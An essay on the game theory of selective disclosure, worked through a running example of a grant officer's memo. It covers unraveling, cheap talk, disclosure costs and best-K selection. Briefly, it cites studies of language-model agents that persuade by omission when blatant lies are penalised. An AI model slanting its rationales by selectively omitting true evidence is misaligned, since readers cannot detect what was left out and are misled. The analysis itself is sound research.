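# Selective Disclosure of Evidence in Written Rationales

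## Evidence that can be left out but not invented

A written rationale is a text that gives reasons for a decision, recommendation or answer. Rationales appear in court judgments, grant reports, medical referrals and the explanations that language models attach to their answers. Often every fact in a rationale is true and checkable, but the writer still chose which facts to include. Selective disclosure of evidence means choosing them to favour the conclusion. Economists have modelled it since the early 1980s, at first between sellers and buyers. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) opens with a share offering presented with an audited financial statement and a furnace salesman with a chart of lifetime costs. The investor and the householder may have good reason to trust the figures they see, but they cannot directly tell which figures the seller left out.

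Suppose a foundation must decide whether to fund a tutoring project. A programme officer has ten findings about the project, some of which may count against it, but the foundation's form has room for only three. The officer writes a memo that recommends funding and cites three findings: pupils in the pilot gained more in reading than pupils on the waiting list, the auditors approved the accounts, and the cost per pupil was under budget. All three are true, and a committee member could confirm them in an afternoon.

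The three findings would give the committee member decent grounds for optimism if they had been drawn from the file at random, but the officer chose them. She could have written the same memo from a file of ten favourable findings or from one with three favourable findings and seven damning ones. Because the form has room for only three, he can infer little about which file she had from the absence of the other seven alone. An empty slot on the form would be more suspicious. He can reason this way only if he knows that the file holds ten findings, and usually a reader sees three findings without knowing whether the writer had three to choose from or forty.

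### The disclosure game

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, called this kind of situation a "persuasion game"; "disclosure game" is now as common. A sender has information, and a receiver has to act without it. In Milgrom's version, a salesman holds N pieces of data about a product, and a buyer decides how many units to order. The salesman earns more commission on a larger order, so he wants a large one whatever the quality, while the buyer wants an order that suits the quality. The salesman may report or conceal any piece of data, but he cannot misreport it. Milgrom suggests that truth-in-advertising laws might prevent misreporting, as might the fact that a product demonstration would expose it. Verifiable evidence is evidence that the sender can withhold but cannot fabricate, because the receiver can check it. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, put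 the rule in courtroom terms: the sender must share nothing but the truth, although she need not share all of it.

In the formal model, a message is a set of possibilities that must include the true one. Suppose the reading gain in the pilot was 6 points. The officer may write "6 points", "at least 4 points", or nothing, which is equivalent to naming every possible gain. She may not write "at least 8 points". She can be as vague as she likes, but she cannot write anything false, so the messages available to her depend on the facts. If the gain had been 2 points, she could not have written "at least 4 points".

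A later version, in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), is closer to the memo. The sender sees the true state of the world, θ, and N noisy pieces of evidence about it, and can show the receiver at most K of them. In the memo, the pool N is ten and the capacity K is three. The receiver then takes an action a, and her payoff, −(a − θ)², is highest when a matches θ. The sender's payoff is a, so he gains from any increase in a, whatever the truth. He can slant the evidence by concealment, which means showing fewer pieces than the capacity allows, or by selection, which means filling the capacity with the most favourable pieces from a larger pool. A reader who counts the findings will not notice selection.

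The solution of such a game is an equilibrium, which consists of a strategy for each player and beliefs for the receiver, such that neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Milgrom states three conditions. The buyer places the best order given what he has concluded from the report. The salesman chooses the truthful report that brings the largest order. The buyer's conclusions fit how the salesman actually behaves. The third condition matters most. If officers at this foundation always cite their three best findings, then in equilibrium the committee reads every memo as somebody's three best findings and discounts it accordingly.

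Milgrom also had to rule out the case where the buyer ignores every report. The salesman may then as well report nothing useful, and neither can gain by changing alone. Milgrom thought it unreasonable that a buyer would disregard precise information about the product, so he required the buyer to form a conclusion from any report and act on it. Ali and colleagues add explicitly that the receiver, here the buyer, never believes something the message has ruled out. Within those limits, he draws inferences from what the salesman leaves out as well as from what he says. If the buyer can also tell that something is missing, his suspicion can force the salesman to disclose everything. This argument is known as unraveling.

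### Cheap talk

Suppose the memo's only sentence were "This is an excellent project." Any officer could write that about any project. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines cheap talk as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. In *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Wolitzky, 2024), the formal difference is that the available messages depend on the facts when evidence is verifiable, but not in cheap talk.

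If the committee can only approve or reject the project, and the officer wants approval regardless of the project's quality, her sentence conveys no information. If it ever persuaded the committee, officers with bad projects would write it too, and the committee would start ignoring it.

Cheap talk can do better when the two sides partly agree. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) showed that the sender then reports, in effect, only which of several ranges the truth lies in. These ranges can be coarse. Suppose a project's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the committee wants to give a score equal to the quality, and the officer wants a score 0.1 higher. Under the conditions in Wolitzky's slides, the most she can credibly convey is whether quality is above or below 0.3. The committee gives 0.15 if she says "below" and 0.65 if she says "above".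 An officer whose project has a quality of exactly 0.3 would like a score of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so she has no reason to misreport. With three or more ranges, some officers would always gain by claiming a higher range than the true one.

Talk can be credible when the two sides' interests agree only on a side question. Wolitzky describes a seller who has two goods, earns the same from either, and faces a buyer who will take at most one. The seller can credibly say which good is better, and in the example this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that talk generally leads to efficient outcomes and the view that it is never credible.

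Most real writing falls between the two models. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats them as the extremes of a continuum, where lies are impossible at one end and carry no penalty at the other. A rationale usually mixes sentences from both ends.

### How much one finding should move a reader

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs on new evidence, then takes a short form:

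odds after seeing the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

In Farina and colleagues' laboratory game, an urn is red or yellow with equal probability and holds balls marked A, B, C or D in proportions that depend on its colour. The red urn can stand for a good project and each ball for a finding.

| Ball drawn | Share in red urn | Share in yellow urn | Likelihood ratio for red | Probability of red after one random draw |
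|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 10% | 4.5 | 82% |
| B | 25% | 20% | 1.25 | 56% |
| C | 20% | 25% | 0.8 | 44% |
| D | 10% | 45% | 0.22 | 18% |

The reader starts at even odds, 1 to 1. One A raises them to 4.5 to 1, a probability of 4.5/5.5, or 82%. A likelihood ratio above 1 favours red, a ratio below 1 favours yellow, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Milgrom calls one observation more favourable than another if it leaves the reader more optimistic whatever he believed beforehand. He proves that this holds exactly when its likelihood ratio is higher for every comparison of a better state with a worse one.

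Ratios from separate draws multiply. One A and one D give 4.5 × 10/45 = 1, so a reader who sees both balls is back at even odds. If the sender shows him only the A, and he takes it for the only draw, he stops at 82%. That gap of 32 percentage points is the work of one true ball and one omitted one. (Multiplying is legitimate here because the draws are independent once the colour of the urn is fixed. Findings from a single pilot may not be, since one unusually good school could lie behind several of them.)

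The ratio of 4.5 applies to a ball drawn at random. When the sender has chosen the ball, the reader needs to compare how often a sender with a red urn would have an A to show with how often a sender with a yellow urn would. Given enough draws, both nearly always would, so the reader learns almost nothing from seeing an A. A sceptical reader correctly accounts for how the evidence was chosen. A naive reader still uses 4.5 and infers nothing from what is missing. Treating selected evidence as a random sample is called selection neglect.

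### What a reader can check in a rationale

Quotations, cited data and calculations are much like verifiable evidence. The committee member can look up the auditors' letter, find the reading scores and redo the division that gives the cost per pupil. Arguments also belong in this group, because a reader can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises using only the text, and the writer's financial interest in the conclusion doesn't affect whether it follows.

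The match is imperfect, though. Checking takes time and skill, and a claim that nobody will ever check is close to cheap talk, even if it could be checked. Farina and colleagues note that economists commonly justify assuming verifiability by pointing to a regulator who can punish lies, but that such a regulator needs resources and may be able to verify only some of the evidence. The officer can also select within a single item, by quoting the auditors accurately but stopping before their next sentence, or by reporting the reading test because pupils did worse in mathematics.

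Other parts of a rationale cannot be checked at all. If the officer writes that she gave most weight to the reading gain, or describes what led her to the decision, no document can confirm or refute her.

The committee member can confirm a reading gain from one table, but to confirm the statement "I found nothing against the project", he needs the whole file and some assurance that the officer looked for problems. Milgrom's basic model assumes that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know" along with the product data, an assumption he called an extreme form of the idea. He suggested making N a random number that the buyer cannot verify, but did not explore this. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a related problem, in which the receiver is unsure both of the facts and of how much the sender knows about them. This seems the most damaging difference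 between the memo and the textbook game, because a sceptical reader needs some idea of what evidence the writer had in order to correct for what was left out.

*Verification Required* (2026) describes MixTalk, a game between two language-model agents in which the receiver has tools that can check claims about some of the sender's information but not all of it. Each check may be costly or noisy. The sender incurs a penalty when a perfectly reliable tool contradicts an explicit claim, which the paper says is meant to make blatant lies unattractive relative to omission, selective disclosure or softer persuasion. The penalty is sensible, but it does not change the incentive to omit evidence, because a writer who can no longer invent a good finding still has a reason to leave out a bad one.

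*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) adds a penalty for offering nothing checkable, which it calls a "cost of silence". The receiver audits a proposal with some probability and on a limited budget, and in ambiguous cases rejects proposals whose stated reasons are incomplete or inconclusive. The penalty applies to an agent that gives no auditable reasons, so the programme officer, who gives three and withholds seven findings, would pass.

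### Two things a writer can leave out

Suppose the officer backed the project because its founder is an old friend, but she doesn't mention this in the memo. She has left out the true cause of her decision. If she also leaves out a finding in the file that half the tutors quit within a year, she has omitted a consideration against her conclusion. People often use a word like "rationalisation" for both omissions, but either can occur without the other. An officer could admit the friendship and still leave out the finding about the tutors, or she could present all ten findings fairly and not mention the friend.

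Selective disclosure of evidence concerns considerations missing from the rationale. The reading gain bears on whether the project works, regardless of why the officer recommended it, and a committee member with access to the file could repair the omission by reading the other seven findings. The friendship is a hidden cause that the file would not reveal. It still matters indirectly, because a reader who knew of it would better understand how the officer chose her three findings.

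### When a writer has a motive to omit

The most obvious motive for leaving out evidence is that the writer benefits if her recommendation is accepted. The standard example is a salesman on commission, and an officer whose standing depends on how many of her projects win funding is in a similar position. An officer who sincerely believes in the project may also leave out the tutor finding because she thinks it is a fluke that would only mislead the committee. Readers should draw the same inference in both cases, because it depends on the rule she uses to select findings, not on whether she is sincere.

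Timing can also create a motive. Suppose the director has already approved the grant and asks the officer for a memo to put on record. She may have nothing to gain from the project, and she no longer needs to persuade anyone to fund it. But the memo is now meant to make a past decision look sound, so a finding against it would be embarrassing, and she searches the file for support.

An officer with neither motive, who is judged only on whether the committee decides well, would report the three findings that should most influence the decision, including the one about the tutors. She would also leave out seven findings, because the form has only three slots. If all three of her findings were favourable, the committee could take them nearly at face value, because she would have found nothing more important on the other side. The committee should trust the same page much less if it came from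 the officer with the friend, but a committee member may have no way of knowing which officer wrote it.

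## Why full disclosure should follow, and when it does not

Suppose an outside evaluator grades every project at the foundation from 1 to 5, and each grade is equally common. The officer can attach the evaluator's letter to her memo or leave it out, but she cannot alter it. The committee gives more money to projects it expects to be better, and she wants as much as she can get. An officer whose project got a poor grade might leave the letter out, hoping the committee will assume the project is average.

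Suppose the committee reads a missing letter as a 3, the average of the five grades. Officers with a 4 or a 5 will then attach their letters, since leaving them out costs them money. Once they do, a missing letter can only mean a 1, a 2 or a 3, so the committee should read it as a 2. The officer with a 3 now does better to attach hers. That leaves only the 1s and 2s, so the committee should read a missing letter as a 1.5, and the officer with a 2 attaches hers too. The officer with a 1 can attach her letter or not, because the committee now knows that a missing letter means a 1.

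The rounds are only a way to follow the reasoning. People who can think it through reach the last step before anyone writes a memo.

*Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids* (Hart and Grossman, 1980) gave an early version of this argument, and *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) generalised it. In Grossman's example, a seller has a box that holds up to 100 apples and may label it as vaguely as he likes, provided the label is true. If the label reads "at least six apples", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". The buyer needs no experience of this seller to work that out. Grossman chose a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again because that seller has the most to gain from misleading the buyer.

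### The theorem

Milgrom proved that in every equilibrium where the buyer takes reports seriously, the salesman discloses everything that bears on the order. The proof is short. Let x be the salesman's data, r(x) the report he makes when he has those data, and θ the quality of the product. He could always have reported x exactly, so the report he chooses must leave the buyer at least as optimistic as the exact data would:

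E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)] for every x

The buyer's estimates are right on average because his conclusions fit the salesman's behaviour. Averaged over all the data the salesman might have had, both sides therefore equal E[θ], the overall average quality. If the left side were sometimes smaller and never larger, its average would be smaller. So the two sides must be equal, and the buyer learns as much about quality from the report as he would have from the data.

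If officers with a 4 and a 5 both wrote "at least 4", the committee would value both projects at 4.5. The officer with the 4 would gain half a grade, and the officer with the 5 would lose the same amount. She could prevent this by attaching her letter. Whenever officers with different grades send the same message, at least one has a grade above the group's average, and she wants to reveal her grade.

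Grossman concluded that where disclosure is free, a law that compels it is unnecessary and may do harm, because sellers who fear lawsuits will bury the important facts under irrelevant ones. He also warned against extending this conclusion to cases where disclosure is costly. Sellers in real markets often stay silent, and nearly thirty years later Dranove and Jin's survey, *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010), still listed this failure to unravel first among its theoretical questions.

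The argument needs all of the following:

- The sender knows the quality, and the receiver knows that she knows it.
- The receiver knows what information to expect and notices when it is missing.
- The sender can prove the exact truth and cannot state a falsehood.
- Showing and checking the evidence cost nothing, and there is room for all of it.
- The sender wants the receiver to think as well of the project as possible, and the receiver knows this.
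- Any improvement in the receiver's opinion gets the sender a better result.
- The receiver draws the right inference from silence, and the sender expects him to.

A memo with an evaluator's letter comes close to meeting the whole list, at least if the committee can vary the size of the grant. Most rationales don't. (The last item fails with a naive reader.)

### Knowing what is missing

The committee notices a missing letter because every project has one. Grossman notes in a footnote that when only a few specific facts matter, a buyer can ask for them. But so many things can be wrong with a house that a buyer may not know what to ask. Grossman thought broad disclosure laws were meant to solve this problem.

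A grant memo is more like the house. Half the tutors quit within a year, but a committee member who has never thought about staff turnover won't notice that the memo doesn't mention it, so he can't hold the omission against the officer who wrote it. A form with a line for staff turnover would help a good deal, even if the officer could leave it blank, because the committee would see the blank.

### When disclosure costs something

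Ali and colleagues trace the study of disclosure costs to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and proof costs the sender 0.1 in the same units. If the reader takes silence to mean 0.5, senders above 0.6 prove their quality. The silent senders then average 0.3, so senders above 0.4 prove theirs too. The threshold keeps falling in smaller steps until it settles at 0.2. A sender of quality 0.2 gets 0.1 whether she proves her quality (0.2 minus the cost) or stays silent (the average of everyone from 0 to 0.2).

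In this example, senders stay silent below twice the cost. At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody discloses anything.

Adding a sentence to a rationale is usually a very small burden for the writer. If that burden is 0.01, a reader should put a silent writer below 0.02, so "omitted for reasons of space" is a weak excuse for leaving out anything important. A hard limit, like the three slots on the foundation's form, is a better excuse. Confidentiality and the effort required of the reader can be larger burdens. In Grossman's example, a doctor would have to put a patient through four years of medical school before the patient could appreciate his work on ulcers. The doctor could instead say that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, but that would be cheap talk.

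When facts are too costly to convey, Grossman's remedy is to guarantee the outcome. A lawyer doesn't need to explain every case he has lost if he offers to charge $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss. In Grossman's model, even a monopolist offers a full guarantee, because buyers take anything less as a sign of low quality. This holds only if the buyer can't affect whether the product fails and both sides can observe the failure. Grossman was surprised that guarantees were not more common. Writers of rationales seldom offer them, although an officer could agree to have her next budget depend on whether the project works.

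### When the sender can prove only part of the truth

Suppose the evaluator's letter certifies only that the project "meets the standard", which requires a grade of at least 3. Officers with a 3, a 4 or a 5 all attach the letter, and the committee values each of their projects at 4. Officers with a 1 or a 2 have no letter, and the committee values their projects at 1.5. The officer with a 5 would like to prove her grade, but she has no other evidence. Unraveling therefore separates the two groups but does not reveal the grades within them.

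According to Escudé's *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (2024), Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990) introduced this kind of partial verifiability. For the grades to unravel completely, each officer needs a message that no officer with a worse grade could truthfully send. She does not need to prove that her project is no better than she claims, because nobody would suspect her of hiding good news. A letter reading "at least 4" would be enough for an officer with a 4.

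This condition is hard for a rationale to meet. The officer can document every fact in the project's favour and still be unable to prove that the project as a whole is at least a 4, because something else in the file might lower its score to a 3. Rationales probably fail this condition more often than any other on the list, even when the writer is honest.

### When the reader does not know what the writer wants

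The committee could read a missing grade as a 1 because it knew the officer wanted the money. Now suppose that half of all officers want their project funded and the other half want it stopped, perhaps because it competes with one of their own, and the committee can't tell which kind it has. If it reads silence as a 3, supporters attach a 4 or a 5 and opponents attach a 1 or a 2. Four officers in ten, the supporters with low grades and the opponents with high ones, hide a grade that counts against what they want. The missing grades still average 3, so the committee's reading is correct and nothing unravels.

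Ali and colleagues adopt a condition from Seidmann and Winter (1997), who studied which preferences lead to full disclosure. For every message there must be a "worst-case type", such that every sender who could truthfully send the message would rather have the reader know the truth about her than assume she is that type. The reader can then discourage vagueness by assuming the worst case. With supporters and opponents there is no such type, because an opponent who holds a 5 would prefer that the reader assume a 1.

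A rationale usually meets this condition better than the others, because its conclusion shows which way the writer is arguing. If a memo recommends funding, the reader should suspect that any omitted findings count against funding. The direction is much harder to guess when a referee's report criticises and praises equally, or when a background paper makes no recommendation.

Even when everybody knows what the sender wants, full disclosure may not benefit her. Ali and colleagues consider a buyer who can prove to a monopolist how much she values a good. If she proves her exact value, he charges that amount and she gains nothing. She can do better by proving only that her value lies within a range. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a buyer whose value is 0.4 proves only that it is at most 0.5, the seller does best to charge 0.25, and she gains 0.15.

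Their main result applies to settings like this, where full disclosure never benefits the sender. The disclosure game then has an equilibrium close to almost any outcome the sender could have reached by committing in advance to a rule for releasing information. In one application, a customer who may show genetic test results to an insurer could end up with nearly the best terms that any such rule would have given her. In another equilibrium, she is worse off than if she could not disclose anything. The model does not determine which equilibrium will occur.

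### "I did not look into that"

So far the committee has known that the officer holds a letter, but often the writer may really have nothing to show. A writer can prove what she knows but not that she knows nothing. Dye (1985) studied this problem, and Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, describes his model as one in which a sender may have no evidence and a sender who has some can pretend to have none. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the idea for company managers and investors in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

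Let quality again be equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and let q be the probability that the sender knows it. Senders who know it disclose above some threshold t and stay silent below it. The reader's estimate after silence averages two groups:

- senders who know nothing, who make up a share 1 − q of all senders and have an average quality of 1/2
- senders who are hiding something, who make up a share qt and have an average quality of t/2

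A sender exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between the two choices, so t equals the reader's estimate after silence:

t = [(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

Multiplying out gives qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

| Probability q that the sender knows the quality | Threshold, and reader's estimate after silence | Share of all senders who are silent | Share of silent senders who are hiding something |
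|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

At q = 0.5, a sender whose project is worthless gets an estimate of 0.41 by staying silent. The reader is still right on average, because he marks down every silent sender, including those who know nothing. Their projects are worth 0.5 on average, but he values them at 0.41, or at 0.24 when q is 0.9, because he can't tell them apart from senders who are hiding something. As q approaches 1, the threshold falls to zero and the original theorem holds again.

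In a rationale, the excuse is "I did not look into that". It is often true, since nobody looks into everything, and a reader can rarely disprove it. The calculation also assumes that the reader knows q, and a reader who is wrong about q can badly misjudge silence. Suppose q is really 0.9 but the reader believes it is 0.5. He values a silent sender's project at 0.41, so every sender with evidence of a lower value stays silent, and the silent senders' projects are really worth 0.27 on average. An institution can weaken the excuse by requiring the writer to look. If the foundation orders an evaluation of every project, an officer can no longer plausibly claim that she hasn't seen one.

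Later events sometimes show that the excuse was false. Jung and Kwon point out that after investors hear bad news from another source, managers may release figures showing that things are not as bad as investors feared. The managers evidently had the figures already, but withheld them while investors had a higher opinion of the company than the figures justified. Likewise, if a newspaper reports that most of the tutors have left, and the officer replies the same afternoon with a table showing that only half did, she probably had the table when she wrote the memo.

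Uncertainty about what the sender holds doesn't always lead to silence. Gao and Lu (2024) model an investor who may find evidence about a company and may then find further evidence that helps to interpret it. The investor takes a position in the company's shares, discloses some or all of the evidence, and then closes the position. In this model the investor always discloses the initial evidence, even though the market doesn't know whether there is any. One likely reason is that an investor can profit from bad news by betting on a fall in the share price, which the programme officer can't do with her own project.

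A writer may also choose not to learn the whole truth. In Escudé's model, the sender secretly chooses what to learn, at no cost, before she reports. Suppose 40% of projects are good and the committee funds any project with at least a 60% chance of being good. If the officer commissions a study that shows for certain which projects are good, 40% of projects get money. She can instead commission a looser study, which every good project and 44% of the bad ones pass. A project that passes then has a 60% chance of being good, so two thirds of projects get money, even though the officer reports every result in full.

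Escudé shows that this pattern is general. If the sender can prove some news that is better than what the receiver already believed, she reveals everything she has learned, and she influences him by choosing what not to find out. This holds even with some kinds of partial proof that would have prevented unraveling if her information had been fixed from the start. The receiver does best when he can verify only conclusive good news, because the sender then has a reason to find out the whole truth. If a committee accepts "promising" results as proof, its officers have a reason to stop investigating once they have them.

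### When the decision is yes or no

Milgrom's buyer can order any quantity, so every small improvement in his opinion of the product brings the salesman a slightly larger order. But many rationales support a decision with only two outcomes, such as whether a hospital admits a patient or a journal accepts a paper.

Suppose a project's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the committee funds a project if it expects a quality of at least 0.6. Under full disclosure, it funds the best 40% of projects. Suppose instead that every officer whose project has a quality of 0.2 or more writes "quality is at least 0.2". Each statement is true. These projects are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1, so their average quality is 0.6 and the committee funds all of them, or 80% of all projects.

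The officer with a 0.9 could break up this group by proving her grade, but she has no reason to, because her project gets funded either way and she gains nothing from a higher opinion of it. The officers below 0.2 would like to join the group but can't truthfully make the statement. In Milgrom's proof, a sender needs a report that leaves the reader at least as optimistic as the exact data would, but here she only needs one that gets the same decision.

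The committee knows exactly which officers write "at least 0.2", and its estimate is correct. Yet it would have rejected half of the projects it funds if it had seen their quality. If its gain from a project is the quality minus 0.6, the losses on those projects exactly cancel the gains on the good ones, so it does no better than if it had refused to read memos and funded nothing.

Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, analyse this problem for any finite number of actions. Their game is otherwise similar to Milgrom's in the ways that matter. In their example, a buyer can buy nothing, a product, or the product with an add-on. She buys the product if she expects a quality of at least 0.5, and takes the add-on too if she expects at least 0.75. If the seller earns 1 from the bundle and 0.5 from the product alone, his best equilibrium groups products of quality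 above about 0.69 with poor ones between 0.25 and about 0.31. The best products raise the group's average to exactly 0.75, so the buyer takes the bundle for any product in the group. Products between those two ranges sell without the add-on, although they are better than the poor ones in the group.

The seller cannot always use the most profitable grouping. If he earns 0.6 from the product alone, that grouping places some products with quality above 0.75 in the group sold without the add-on. Sellers of those products could prove their quality and sell the bundle instead. The grouping would therefore be unstable, and the seller has to use a less profitable one.

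For rationales this seems to me the most troubling of the failures, because it requires so little.

Full disclosure can fail even when the officer holds complete evidence, the committee knows she holds it, and proving it takes no effort or expense. It is enough that the bar is fixed and the officer doesn't care by how much she clears it. Her rationale may accurately say that a candidate "meets the requirements for the post", and the committee may interpret it correctly, but the committee can still appoint people it would have turned down after seeing the full file.

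The failure is weaker when the writer doesn't know the threshold. If the officer thinks the committee's threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 1, each rise in the committee's opinion of her project makes funding a little more likely. An officer with a 0.9 then has a reason to prove it, so the argument from the five grades applies again. The committee loses this advantage if it publishes its threshold.

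### More than one equilibrium

Under Milgrom's conditions, full disclosure is the only outcome once the buyer takes reports seriously. With a yes-or-no decision, it is one of many. If the committee reads "at least 0.2" as exactly 0.2, it rejects the project, and officers at 0.6 or above have to prove that they reach the bar. If it instead accepts any report of "at least 0.4" or higher, it funds 60% of projects. Any cut-off from 0.2 to 0.6 works in the same way, so the share of funded projects can be anything from 40% to 80% with the same officers, evidence and committee. Shishkin and colleagues also find this range in their general model, where payoffs can fall anywhere from those under full revelation to those in the sender's favourite equilibrium.

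Game theorists often narrow such a range by adding a requirement about which equilibria are reasonable. Jiang uses "truth-leaning", from Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017), which requires the sender to disclose everything whenever that is among her best choices, and the receiver to take any unexpected message at face value. This rules out the equilibrium in which the sender never shows any evidence because, if she did, the receiver would assume she was withholding worse evidence.

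Jiang applies the requirement to a hedge fund that trades privately before it opens to investors. The manager can hide when trading began, so he can drop weeks from the start of the record but not from the middle. Suppose the weekly returns were low, high, low, high, high. In Jiang's model, the value of a record taken at face value depends only on the number of high returns minus the number of low ones. The last two weeks score 2, and so do the last four, even though they include a low return. In equilibrium the manager shows at least the last four weeks. A fund that had traded for only two weeks could not have produced the longer record, so investors trust the longer record more. However long the record is, investors still can't rule out that the manager dropped a bad start, and full disclosure fails for the same reason as in Dye's model.

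The truth-leaning requirement is plausible for people who find honesty slightly easier than concealment, but a committee and its officers need not satisfy it. If the officers habitually write "at least 0.2" and the committee accepts it, no officer gains by changing her memos alone. The committee could try to change the habit by announcing that it will read every "at least" as "exactly". If the officers believe the announcement, those above the bar will prove their grades, and the committee will be right to reject the rest.

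## Choosing a few favourable points from a larger pool

The evaluator's letter was a single document, and the committee knew when it was missing. The programme officer chose three findings from a file of ten, but they fill every slot on the form, so nothing looks missing.

In the same 1981 article, Milgrom supposed that the buyer can take in only K of the salesman's N pieces of data, and he found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the K most favourable. In this equilibrium, the buyer takes a vague report to mean the lowest value its wording allows, and he assumes that no unreported piece is better than the worst reported one. If the salesman reports fewer than K pieces, the buyer assumes that every unreported piece is as bad as it could be.

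With a buyer like this, the salesman gains by replacing a weaker piece of evidence with a stronger one, and loses by leaving a slot empty. So he shows his K strongest pieces, which makes the buyer's assumptions correct.

Suppose each finding carried a grade from 1 to 5 and the memo showed a 5 and two 4s. The committee would learn that the other seven findings are 4s at best. If the memo showed three 5s, the committee would learn nothing about the other seven. An officer with ten 5s would want to distinguish herself from an officer with three 5s and seven 1s, but both can show only three 5s. Unraveling requires a message that no sender with worse evidence could truthfully send, and the officer with ten 5s has no such message.

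Farina and colleagues point out that their version of the game has other equilibria, including some in which senders show fewer than K pieces. Showing the best K is the only equilibrium in which a more favourable page always gets a better response, and the calculations that follow assume this equilibrium.

### The memo, worked through

Suppose half of all projects are good. Each finding about a good project is favourable with probability 0.7, and each finding about a bad project with probability 0.3, independently of the others. A memo about one project lists three favourable findings. The chance that the project is good depends on how the writer chose those findings.

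If somebody drew three findings from the file blindfolded, each favourable one has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3:

(0.7/0.3)³ = 12.7, and 12.7/13.7 = 0.93

If the officer picked the best three of ten, the committee should ask how often each kind of project produces a file with at least three favourable findings. The chance of two or fewer is

good project: 0.3¹⁰ + 10 × 0.7 × 0.3⁹ + 45 × 0.7² × 0.3⁸ = 0.002

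bad project: 0.7¹⁰ + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ + 45 × 0.3² × 0.7⁸ = 0.383

So a writer can fill the page with favourable findings for 99.8% of good projects and 61.7% of bad ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.998/0.617 = 1.62, and given a full page, the probability that the project is good is 1.62/2.62 = 0.62.

If she picked the best three of fifty points, the chance that a bad project has fewer than three favourable points is about 0.000004 (the same sum, with 50 and 1,225 in place of 10 and 45, and the powers raised to match). Almost every bad project can therefore supply three, so the ratio is effectively 1 and the probability stays at 0.50.

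Now suppose the form had room for all ten findings and she still listed three. The committee would count the seven blanks as seven unfavourable findings:

(0.7/0.3)³ × (0.3/0.7)⁷ = (3/7)⁴ = 0.034, and 0.034/1.034 = 0.03

The memo is worded the same way and is equally accurate in all four cases, so checking every finding against its source would not help a committee member tell which case he was in.

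### When the reader does not know the size of the pool

These calculations assume that the committee knows how many findings the officer had. Suppose instead that it thinks a file is equally likely to hold three findings or ten, whatever the quality of the project. The form again has three slots. The chance of a page with three favourable findings is then

good project: ½ × 0.343 + ½ × 0.998 = 0.671

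bad project: ½ × 0.027 + ½ × 0.617 = 0.322

and the probability that the project is good is 0.671/(0.671 + 0.322) = 0.68.

This figure is well below 0.77, the midpoint between 0.93 and 0.62, because a perfect page is evidence of a large file. A file of ten findings produces a perfect page more than four times as often as a file of three. After reading the memo, the committee should raise its estimate of the chance that the file held ten findings from 50% to 81%. If the two possible file sizes were three and fifty, the figure would be 0.57.

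An officer whose file held only three findings, all favourable, deserves 0.93 but gets 0.68, so she would gain by proving that her file is short. If officers like her could prove this, the committee would assume that everybody else had ten findings, and the size of the file would unravel much as the evaluator's grades did. But writers can rarely prove that no other findings exist.

A longer form doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the form has unlimited room, the file again holds three findings or ten, and the committee expects the officer to list every favourable finding and nothing else. Three listed findings now give a probability of 0.55, compared with 0.03 when the committee knew that the file held ten. Listing a fourth would show the committee that the file holds ten and that the other six are unfavourable. The ratio would be (7/3)⁴ × (3/7)⁶ = 0.18, which gives a probability of 0.16.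 An officer with four favourable findings therefore does better to list only three.

Jiang describes a model by Shin (2003) with a similar structure. The evidence consists of favourable and unfavourable signals. The sender can show any of them, and the receiver doesn't know how many there are. Unraveling fails for the same reason as in Dye's model. Farina and colleagues also extend their model to a pool of unknown size, in the simple case where the sender can show one signal, favourable or unfavourable. Their main predictions about pool size still hold.

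Readers have reason to doubt even a writer who volunteers some bad news. In Dziuda's (2011) model, as Jiang describes it, some senders always disclose everything. Receivers discount their messages less, so a strategic sender includes some unfavourable evidence to pass for one of them. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (Antić and Pei, 2026) reports a related result by Gao (2025), in which a sender with a very large supply of signals sometimes shows bad ones so that her selection matches what another state of the world would have produced. An officer could do the same by adding one minor weakness to her memo.

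### More room and more to choose from

Suppose the committee gains equally from funding a good project and from rejecting a bad one. Without a memo it would be right half the time. With a memo, and knowing the size of the file, it makes the right decision this often:

| Slots on the form | File of 3 | File of 5 | File of 10 | File of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 58% | 51% | 50% |
| 3 | 78% | 84% | 69% | 50% |
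| 5 | 78% | 84% | 90% | 50% |
| 10 | 78% | 84% | 90% | 52% |

Farina and colleagues prove that more slots never hurt the committee in their model, because a reader who sees the five best findings also sees the three best. But extra slots don't always help. With a file of ten findings, the committee decides as well with five slots as with ten, because it only needs to know whether at least half of the findings are favourable.

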